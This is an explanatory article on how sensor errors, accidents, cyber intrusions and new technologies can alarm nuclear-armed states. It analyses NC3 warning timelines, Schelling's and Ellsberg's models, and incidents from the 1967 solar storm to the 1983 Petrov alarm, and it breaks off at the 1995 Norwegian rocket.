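# How Emerging Technologies Can Alarm Nuclear-Armed States or Make Them Desperate Without Any Adversary Action

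## How nuclear deterrence and attack warning work

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. A government holds back from attacking because it expects retaliation, and it keeps its own weapons ready because it suspects that others might not hold back. Much of the information behind these beliefs comes from satellites, radars, computers and intelligence reports, any of which can be wrong. So a nuclear-armed state can conclude that an attack is under way, or that it is about to lose its power to retaliate, when no rival has attacked or decided to. Artificial intelligence, cyber operations and new kinds of sensor have added to the ways this could happen in a system of deterrence and warning that took shape in the 1950s and 1960s.

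### Retaliation and the forces that survive

A threat to retaliate does little to deter an enemy that can first destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before the other side uses them. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. Survivability is the ability of nuclear forces to escape destruction in a first strike.

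Suppose a state keeps all 200 of its warheads in silos whose locations its rival knows, and the rival can destroy 95 per cent of them in one strike. Ten would survive. If the state moved half of its warheads to submarines that the rival cannot find, the same strike would leave 105, and striking first would look much less attractive.

When both sides have forces like that, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, a condition called crisis stability. If both sides' forces are vulnerable, both governments know that whoever strikes first will fare better.

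A state might strike first for either of two reasons. Pre-emption means striking because an enemy attack seems imminent. For example, a government that believes the other side will launch missiles tonight launches its own this afternoon. Prevention means striking because a rival will probably become more dangerous later, such as when it finishes a missile defence in five years. A preventive attacker need not believe that war is already coming, only that war now would be better than war or surrender later.

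### From a heat plume to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The American system has the best public record. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

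If Russia launched missiles at the United States from its own territory, each rocket would burn for several minutes and give off a great deal of heat. American infrared satellites would detect the plume about one minute after launch, according to a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group. Ground stations would process the data and send them to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces.

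Officers then have to work out what the satellites have picked up. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning divides the job into detection, discrimination and notification (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). Detection means finding a launch amid background noise such as solar glare or the aurora. Discrimination means judging from the launch's location and heading whether it threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

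In every warning system, reducing false reports increases the risk of missed or late ones. Operators can adjust the balance, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, but they want nearly error-free warning of an attack on North America.

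It is easier to tell a missile test from an attack when the state conducting the test announces it in advance, but states do not do this consistently. Russia says it remains committed to notifying the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that an American proposal to extend launch notification to China, Britain and France had not won agreement by May 2026, and that China reportedly gave the United States little notice of a submarine missile test that July.

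If the officers are confident enough that the threat is real, they convene an emergency conference. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs what happens next, partly from interviews with a former STRATCOM commander. Increasingly senior people join the call, including, if necessary, the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. If a massive surprise attack appeared to be under way, the officers would probably bring in the president at once. Ground radars in places such as Greenland and Alaska can begin to track the missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch, but the president may decide before the radars have confirmed anything.

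To order a launch, the president reads out a code that proves his identity. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

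### Why two kinds of sensor

The American warning system waits for its radars, even though they detect an attack late, because of a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service explains that the system draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, before telling leaders that an attack is real. Sunlight can fool an infrared sensor, which responds to heat, but it won't fool a radar. A radar responds to objects, so a satellite or a piece of debris might fool it.

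Checking satellite reports against radar reports makes a false alarm less likely, as some invented numbers show. If each system gives a false report on one day in a thousand, and the causes are unrelated, both will err on the same day about once in a million days. But if one computer handles both streams of data, a single fault could produce two false reports, and the average gap between such days would shrink from a million days towards a thousand.

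### The minutes left for a decision

A missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. A leader who wants to launch before the warheads land has only part of that time to decide, because the other steps before a launch take up the rest.

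In an attack with a flight time of 30 minutes, radar detection takes up ten. Another seven or so are needed for missiles launched in response to get clear of the area under attack. According to a 1975 RAND report in a collection from the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, Minuteman missiles would need about seven minutes after a president's decision to reach high altitude. That leaves about 13 minutes for officers to assess the attack, assemble the conference and brief the president, and for the president to decide. This is consistent with some analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. In a submarine attack with a flight time of 15 minutes, only about eight minutes would be left for all of these steps and detection.

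Other estimates allow more time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts only the launch procedures, two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, which leaves 18 to 28 minutes for everything else. The estimates are all under an hour and differ mostly because they count different things.

Russian leaders may have less time than American ones. Postol (2022) estimated that radar would give them seven or eight minutes' warning of missiles from American submarines, a quarter to a third of the warning American leaders get, because Russia's satellites did not watch for launches across the whole globe.

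### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. Unlike pre-emption, it responds to missiles that sensors indicate are already in the air. The idea appealed to American officials in the late 1950s because it stopped just short of pre-emption but did not require them to absorb an attack before replying. In mid-1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give enough time to fire American missiles "before they are destroyed". The first ballistic missile warning radars provided about fifteen minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive.

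The motive was the vulnerability of the missile silos, which an enemy can target years in advance because they do not move. By 1968, a history from the Air Force's Strategic Air Command described "fire on warning" as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might strike the silos. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted this posture in 1979 under the name "launch under attack," out of concern that a Soviet strike would otherwise leave it unable to retaliate.

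Launch on warning is an option that a president can decline. American submarines would probably survive an attack on US territory, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, so retaliation does not depend on launching before the incoming warheads arrive. Critics therefore question keeping an option that invites a decision within minutes on information that might be false, as American warnings were several times during the Cold War. Defenders reply that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Knight-Boyle largely sides with the critics, arguing that having to use missiles in silos or lose them puts pressure on a president to launch.

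The case for launching before an attack lands is strongest for states whose nuclear forces are least likely to survive it. A state with many submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate. A state that keeps most of its missiles in silos could lose more of them by waiting. False reports are also more dangerous for that state because it is more likely to act on them.

China is now building such a capability. The Pentagon estimated in its December 2025 report on the Chinese military that China's satellites can detect a launch in about 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes, with large ground radars to corroborate it (summarised in Erickson, 2025). The Pentagon expects China to keep refining and training for what it calls "early warning counterstrike" through the rest of the decade (The Washington Times, 2025).

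### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state may react to the other state's fear as well as to real or apparent missiles. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, which gives each a reason to shoot first only because the other has one.

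Schelling tested this intuition with a small game. Two states, A and B, can each wait or strike. If both wait, there is peace and each gets 1. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. If both strike at once, each gets 0. The table lists A's result first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

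Both states do best by waiting. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that B attacks anyway, whether irrationally, by accident, or because A has misjudged what B wants. A's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5*p* if it waits and 0.5 × (1 − *p*) if it strikes. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.2 waiting is better, by 0.7 to 0.4, but at *p* = 0.6 striking is better, by 0.2 to 0.1.

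More generally, the tipping point is 1 − *h*, where *h* is what a successful surprise attack gains for the attacker and costs the victim. *h* is small when most of the victim's forces would survive. If *h* were 0.1 rather than 0.5, A would have to think an attack 90 per cent likely before striking made sense.

In this game, either both states attack or neither does, and fear does not spiral. If *p* is below the tipping point for both states, and both know it, neither has a reason to strike or to worry that the other will strike out of fear. If *p* is above the tipping point for even one of them, that state will strike, and the other can foresee this, so both attack. Further reasoning about what each state thinks the other is thinking does not change the outcome.

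The spiral appears once the players are nervous or, more relevant here, rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given system, reducing one error increases the other. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will therefore act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it mistakes a seagull for a plane and retaliates. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival also starts to act on weaker evidence.

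Invented numbers can illustrate the loop. States A and B both want peace, but in a crisis each starts with a 2 per cent chance of attacking because of a false alarm. Each also responds to the danger from the other by accepting weaker evidence that it is under attack, so its total chance of attacking becomes 2 per cent plus half the other's chance.

1. A faces a 2 per cent danger from B and so rises to 3 per cent. B does likewise.
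2. Each now faces 3 per cent and rises to 3.5.
3. Each faces 3.5 and rises to 3.75, and so on, in ever smaller steps, up to 4.

Mutual fear has doubled the risk, though neither government has decided to attack. If each state added nine-tenths of the other's percentage instead of half, the risk would settle at 20 per cent. If each added all of it, the risk would keep climbing. Schelling's condition for the risk to settle is that the strengths of the two states' reactions multiply to less than one.

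No one knows how strongly real states react in this way, but there is a small documented example of the first step. In peacetime, the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed requires an operator to take two separate actions before releasing a report of a missile in a regional theatre, to prevent accidental reports. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce the two actions to one. The rule covers regional warning reports, not the authority to launch weapons. Still, it relaxes a safeguard against false reports when a false report would do the most harm, and for the same reason as in Schelling's model.

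Both states in the model would be better off if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling even found that if two states were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none at all. He doubted that anyone could enforce such a bargain, because an inspector can count radars but cannot see how long an officer will wait to be sure, which depends on future judgement. Schelling thought it might make more sense for the richer state to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

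## What it means to be alarmed or desperate when no adversary has acted

The nervous states in Schelling's model fear that the other side is about to attack. A government may also fear what will happen to it if it holds back, and it can have either fear without the other.

### Two different beliefs

Alarm is a state's belief that a nuclear attack on it is under way or about to begin. The state usually finds out quickly whether it is right, because the missiles would soon arrive. Desperation is a state's belief that if it waits, it will lose its power to retaliate or something it values as much. That loss could be ten minutes or ten years away. Desperation is close to what the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow calls need, as opposed to opportunity, in explaining why states challenge their rivals.

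Suppose satellites report missiles heading for a country that keeps most of its warheads on hidden submarines. Its government has good reason to be alarmed but little reason to be desperate, because the submarines will still be able to fire tomorrow. Now suppose that a country with all its missiles in silos learns that a rival will be able to destroy every silo within two years. Its government may be desperate even though it doesn't expect an attack this week. A strike it launched in that situation would be preventive. If the same country also receives a warning of incoming missiles, it is both alarmed and desperate, and it has minutes to decide whether to strike.

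Adversary action means a rival's decision to attack, or to do the hostile thing that the alarmed state believes it is doing. A missile launched by a wiring fault is not adversary action, even if it causes damage, because nobody decided to launch it. A rival that is actually jamming a state's radars has acted, even if it never meant to launch anything.

### Four kinds of cause

Sometimes a warning appears or a missile launches because a chip fails, the sun shines into a sensor or a technician leaves a cable plugged in. Nobody chose to threaten anybody, so any alarm that follows arises entirely without adversary action, even if the faulty equipment belongs to the rival.

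A third party might also create the belief on purpose, by breaking into a warning network or forging evidence of an attack. This also counts, because the hostile act is not the rival's. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a version in which the intruder deceives two nuclear states at once and each mistakes the other for the attacker.

The phrase "without adversary action" is only partly true when a state misreads a rival's act as something worse. India and Pakistan came close to such a case in their fighting of May 2025. India's former chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, disclosed in August 2026 that an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) reports that it had run out of fuel while searching for radars near the city of Sargodha. The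 hills have links to Pakistan's nuclear programme, and Chauhan said India had not aimed at them. A retired Indian major general pointed out that the munition had nonetheless struck very accurately, and said the United States took a real interest in the conflict only afterwards (IANS, *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident*, 2026).

If Chauhan is right, India decided to attack Pakistani radars but not a nuclear site. A Pakistani commander who concluded that India had started to destroy the country's nuclear weapons would have been mistaken about the most dangerous aspect of the war, even though the war itself was real. The former Indian army chief Ved Prakash Malik also thinks the strike was inadvertent, and warned in Business Today's *Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent* (2026) that escalation could become harder to control in future.

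A rival's capability can cause fear before the rival has used it. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, traces this to the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. Governments often cannot tell whether a new weapon is for attack or defence, so they assume the worst and respond by building weapons of their own, raising alert levels or even striking first.

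The phrase "without adversary action" fits a rival's new capabilities least well, because the rival decided to build them and may want others to fear them, though it has not decided to attack. The fear may also be justified, unlike a false alarm, which is a mistake by definition. For example, a state may be right to expect that a rival's new satellites will deprive it of its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack in five years' time.

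### Accidental, unauthorised, inadvertent and catalytic war

These causes explain where a belief comes from. A separate set of terms describes how a war that no government planned might begin, though not all writers distinguish these terms in the same way.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls escalation accidental when a state takes an escalatory action it did not intend, because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. It calls escalation inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but misjudges how threatening the action will look, and so crosses the other side's red line without knowing it.

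An unauthorised launch occurs when an officer deliberately launches a weapon without orders. It would be a kind of accident under Horowitz and his co-authors' definition, since the state did not intend it. Treating it separately is useful because the remedies differ. A better-designed switch may prevent a launch by a careless officer, but stopping a determined one requires withholding the launch codes.

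Catalytic war is a war between two states set off by a third party. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The main worry during the Cold War, according to the Modern War Institute, was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but none ever did.

One war could fit several of these descriptions. In Johnson's example, a third party disguises its identity and hacks a state's NC3 systems, and the victim mistakes the hack for the prelude to a rival's attack. The resulting war would be catalytic, but the victim would see its own strike as pre-emption. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, the order would be deliberate and fully authorised, and the only accident would be the mistaken belief behind it.

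### When striking looks better than waiting

A simple model can illustrate how alarm and desperation combine, though its units are arbitrary and nobody knows the true values. Suppose a government must choose immediately between striking and holding back. Let *B* be the harm it avoids by striking in time against a real attack, *C* the harm from striking in error, and *p* the probability that the attack is real.

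Compared with holding back, striking gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It looks better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The table sets *C* at 100 and varies *B*. The last column gives a government's expected gain or loss from striking if it thinks an attack is 30 per cent likely.

| *B* | Probability above which striking looks better | Expected result of striking at 30 per cent |
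|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | −67 |
| 100 | 50% | −40 |
| 400 | 20% | +50 |

A state with most of its forces safely at sea might be in the top row, because acting early saves it little. A state that expects to lose its entire arsenal by waiting might be in the bottom row. Alarm raises *p*, while desperation lowers the threshold *p* has to pass. Two governments can therefore agree from the same evidence that there is a 30 per cent chance of attack and reach opposite conclusions about whether to act early, without either reasoning badly.

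The idea is an old one. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, presented it at a meeting of the American Economic Association in December 1960. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a Soviet government choosing between striking and waiting, and assigned values to three outcomes: no all-out war, striking first and being struck first. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet government would be indifferent between its two options:

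critical risk = (no war − strike first) / (no war − struck first)

The numerator, *C*, is what a state loses by striking when no attack was coming. The denominator, *B* + *C*, is the difference in value between peace and being struck first. The two formulas are therefore the same. Setting *B* to *h* and *C* to 1 − *h* also gives Schelling's tipping point of 1 − *h*.

Ellsberg warned that if the critical risk were low enough, a strike could look rational even in response to highly ambiguous signs of attack, "of the sort generated periodically by any warning system". He recommended raising the critical risk by making retaliatory forces harder to destroy without making them much better at striking first. Missile submarines were one way to do this.

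Ellsberg also showed how a new weapon could increase the danger before anyone decided to use it. His example was a proposal to put American intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A surprise Soviet attack could destroy the missiles, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would do a great deal of damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet government would have more to lose by being struck first, so its critical risk would fall. Striking first would also become more attractive to Washington, which would give the Soviet government more reason to expect an American strike and so raise *p*.

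A state can become desperate because *C* falls as well as because *B* rises. The worse peace looks, the less a state gives up by starting a war in error. Ellsberg's examples of what might make peace look worse included losing a limited war, losing allies and facing uprisings at home. If *B* is 100 and *C* falls from 100 to 25, the threshold drops from 50 to 20 per cent, just as it does when *B* rises to 400 instead. If *C* falls below zero, the state prefers war to peace and will strike even if it is sure that no attack is coming. Such a strike is purely preventive, and no improvement in warning systems would stop it.

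Alarm and desperation can also reinforce each other. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states are more likely to accept risky forms of automation when they fear for their second-strike forces. If the automation then produces more false warnings, the governments receiving them will be those with the lowest thresholds for acting on them.

The model's largest omission is the option to wait for more evidence. The state in the bottom row gains 50 on average by striking at once. If its radars will settle the question in a few minutes, and striking then would still save 300 of the 400, waiting gains 0.3 × 300, or 90, with no risk of striking in error. Waiting remains better unless the delay reduces the amount saved by more than about 233. This is why a state would wait for a second kind of sensor, and it means that even a desperate state usually has a reason to wait if its sensors are good and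 its forces can survive the next few minutes.

The model also leaves out moral restraint. A leader may refuse to kill millions of people on the basis of a probability. A very large *C* cannot fully represent this restraint, because some leaders might refuse even if they were certain of the attack, and at certainty *C* drops out of the formula. Governments also do not normally have a figure for *p*. Ellsberg thought that his framework could not provide answers and was at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

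### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 the sun disrupted the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire that the United States relied on to detect Soviet missiles. Almost half a century later, Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, several of whom had served in the Air Force's weather service, reconstructed what happened in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*.

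That day an unusually active group of sunspots produced three large flares and a burst of radio noise. At one frequency the burst was the strongest anyone had recorded. Nobody was measuring the sun at the radars' frequency of 440 megahertz, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the noise was extreme at that frequency too. The Arctic was close to its season of continuous daylight, and the low sun shone straight into some of the radars, particularly the one in Greenland.

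Officers took the interference for jamming, which Cold War commanders regarded as a potential act of war. The inference was reasonable, since an attacker would have good reason to blind the radars before launching. The Air Force prepared bombers for take-off. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that at least a few crews rushed to their aircraft and some apparently went as far as the runway. If an attack had been coming, they would have had less than 15 minutes to get off the ground.

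The bombers stayed on the ground because the Air Force had recently begun to forecast solar activity. Its forecast centre had opened in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and by 1967 it shared the NORAD complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado with the commanders. Colonel C. K. Anderson and his staff used reports from solar observatories to persuade those commanders that the sun was the likely cause. If the bombers had taken off, the Soviet Union might have been alarmed too, and the same storm was disrupting the radio links that the Air Force would have used to recall them.

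The evidence for the solar burst is excellent because observatories measured it at the time, but the evidence for what commanders thought is much weaker. For that, Knipp and colleagues rely on participants' memories, online tributes to Anderson after his death in 2015, and a 1995 presentation that mentions a "near incident" without describing it. There are no detailed accounts from the individual bomber bases. The interference clearly caused a scare, but it is not clear that anyone came close to ordering a nuclear strike.

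The storm caused alarm even though the Soviet Union had neither attacked nor jammed anything. Strictly, the interference was an ambiguous signal rather than a false alarm, because the radars had stopped working properly but had not reported missiles. Their malfunction was consistent with either an attack or a harmless cause. A solar flare in July 2002 did produce a false alarm, when a NORAD radar site reported several incoming objects that were not there.

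The commanders were probably not alarmed in the full sense, since they could ready bombers without believing an attack was likely. If the precaution does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 50 in a real attack, the model justifies it once the probability of attack exceeds about 2 per cent. Governments will therefore take such precautions fairly often, on thin evidence, and the main danger is how the other side interprets them.

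### The missile that India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan. This case is harder to fit to the definitions because the missile was real and belonged to Pakistan's rival.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and other public evidence. At 18:43:43, Pakistan's air force detected an object 104 kilometres inside India, flying at 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound. It flew south-west, turned towards Pakistan and crossed the border three minutes later. At 18:50:29 it crashed near Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, damaging property but injuring nobody. The Pakistani military said the object was unarmed. Its speed and range indicate that it was almost certainly a BrahMos, a missile that India developed with Russia.

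Pakistan tracked the missile for 406 seconds, 224 of them over its own territory, and may have tracked it incorrectly. Indian officials said the launch site was near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected the missile. Indian defence sources also suggested the missile followed the route it would have taken in a war, though without a target at the end. American intelligence lists the BrahMos as conventional, but a Pakistani official quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) described it as nuclear-capable.

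Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its military grounded all aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. According to Pakistani officials, India did not use the military hotline. India also made no public statement for two days. The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022) cites a US congressional staffer who said that Indian embassy officials in Washington had meanwhile dismissed Pakistan's report as a fabrication.

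India's explanation then changed. The defence ministry first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 the air force dismissed three officers, saying their departures from procedure had caused the launch (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, 2022). In 2024 it told the Delhi High Court that the crew had left the missile's "combat connectors" attached to a junction box (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, 2024). In a court petition quoted by Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, one of the dismissed officers disputed his share of the blame, saying that two colleagues had overridden on-screen warnings about the danger of firing a live weapon.

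On any of these accounts the launch was accidental and there was no adversary action, because nobody in India had decided to fire at Pakistan. If an officer had fired on purpose without orders, the launch would have been unauthorised, but still not adversary action. It would have been adversary action only if the Indian government had ordered it, as some Pakistanis suspected. *BrahMos misadventure*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, saw a "credible chance" that India had launched the missile deliberately. The radar track would have been the same in every case, so Pakistan could learn the difference only from India, and India said nothing when Pakistan most needed to know.

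The Caravan reports that senior Pakistani officers believed by the next day that the enemy missile came from a test gone astray, though their view during the flight is less clear. In 1967, by contrast, American officers took a natural event for a hostile act. The model offers a partial explanation. One missile in peacetime is weak evidence of a nuclear attack, so *p* was low, and one missile could not have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal, so Pakistan would have saved little by reacting at once.

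Neither condition would necessarily hold in a crisis. India's government later told the High Court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The Federation of American Scientists compares the incident with 2019, when India and Pakistan were exchanging air strikes and Pakistan convened the body that controls its nuclear weapons as a signal to India. It also notes that India has begun to store some missiles in sealed tubes that can hold them with their warheads already attached, which shortens the preparations Pakistan might otherwise notice. If Pakistan came to expect a disarming strike with no visible preparation, it would have more reason to treat a single unexplained missile as the start of one, and waiting to find out would be more dangerous.

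## False attack warnings from sensors and the software that reads them

Warning systems routinely produce unexplained readings, though an unexplained missile like India's is rare. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls that American warning officers held about such readings between January 1979 and June 1980. The officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147, or roughly one every four days, about possible threats to North America.

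If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The senators found four such conferences. In October 1979 a falling rocket body triggered a false launch report from a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one started on a course that could have ended in the United States. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, followed failures in NORAD's own computers. A still higher level, the missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

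### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon command centre showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Congress's auditors at the GAO found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had got into the computers handling live warnings. Newspapers reported that an operator had loaded the wrong tape, and that story still circulates. But the declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) indicate that engineers were testing the computers with software whose simulated attack somehow crossed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

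NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). About six minutes into the alarm, satellite data failed to confirm an attack, and the radar sites had detected none either.

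It is harder to establish how many officers believed the warning. That December, NORAD told Hart that its staff had seen "a very high probability" of error almost from the start. But according to a later release from the National Security Archive, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and NORAD had an obvious reason to give a visiting senator the calmer one.

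The alarm also worried the Soviet leadership, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for running tests, but had been refused for lack of money. Afterwards it got a $16 million off-site test centre.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

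At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed Soviet land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

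All of these reports came over the line from NORAD. SAC and the Pentagon also had direct feeds from the satellites and some of the radars, and those feeds showed nothing. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give two other reasons for this conclusion. The numbers did not follow any sequence that an attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

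The fault lay in how NORAD checked its communication lines. It sent the command posts a constant stream of filler messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A circuit in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD could not see this because it had no display of what it was sending.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this triggered other procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

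On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC's screens again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews again started their engines. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, records that officers handled the alarm without escalating it to a threat assessment conference, although GAO lists one. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. In July, though, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

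Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that one of these alarms reached Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in a 3 a.m. call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call reported 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and so does the figure of 2,200, because the chip behind the June alarm was writing 2s. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November.

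Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war, because trained people assessed the data at every step. But the head of GAO told Congress in Bowsher (1985), *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events were still occurring. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officers might have been jumpier if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The senators had good evidence that officers caught the error, but only on two days when they had little other reason to expect an attack. The senators worried instead about whether officers busy tracing stray data would recognise a real attack that followed it.

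### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking warnings from the Oko satellites. The new system, which was supposed to extend Soviet warning time from about 15 minutes to 30, reported one American missile launch, then four more.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the most detailed explanation. The satellite on duty was nearly 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Soviet designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But the date was close to the autumn equinox, and the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over the base, if there were any, would have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor,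 producing a glare that resembled a missile's plume. On this account, the number of apparent launches grew as more clouds caught the light. The three physicists call this a well-supported guess. A year later the Soviet Union apparently dedicated another satellite to watching the same fields from a very different angle, which would be a sensible way to deal with reflections.

Petrov reported a false alarm because he decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Chatham House, a London research institute, lists other reasons, mostly from his later interviews. He had no confirmation from radar, and he had spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew its weaknesses. The console gave the warning a "3", the highest grade of reliability, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the system could reach that grade in those conditions. He later put the odds at 50/50.

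Chatham House also says that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched. This is hard to reconcile with the physicists' account, in which the satellites took turns and only one was watching. If other satellites did agree, their readings added little evidence of an attack, because they shared the same design and the same weakness.

It isn't clear how far the warning travelled. Petrov remembered officers ringing him for more information, so the system may have passed the warning to the General Staff automatically. A different answer from him might not have led to war, because Soviet practice was probably to wait for more than a satellite report before retaliating. Petrov made a mistaken retaliation less likely, but other people and checks could also have prevented one.

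### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Operators at the Olenegorsk radar in the Russian Arctic detected the rocket, which was larger than Norway's earlier research rockets and looked on radar like a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single Trident could have begun a larger attack if its warhead exploded high above Russia and blinded the radars.

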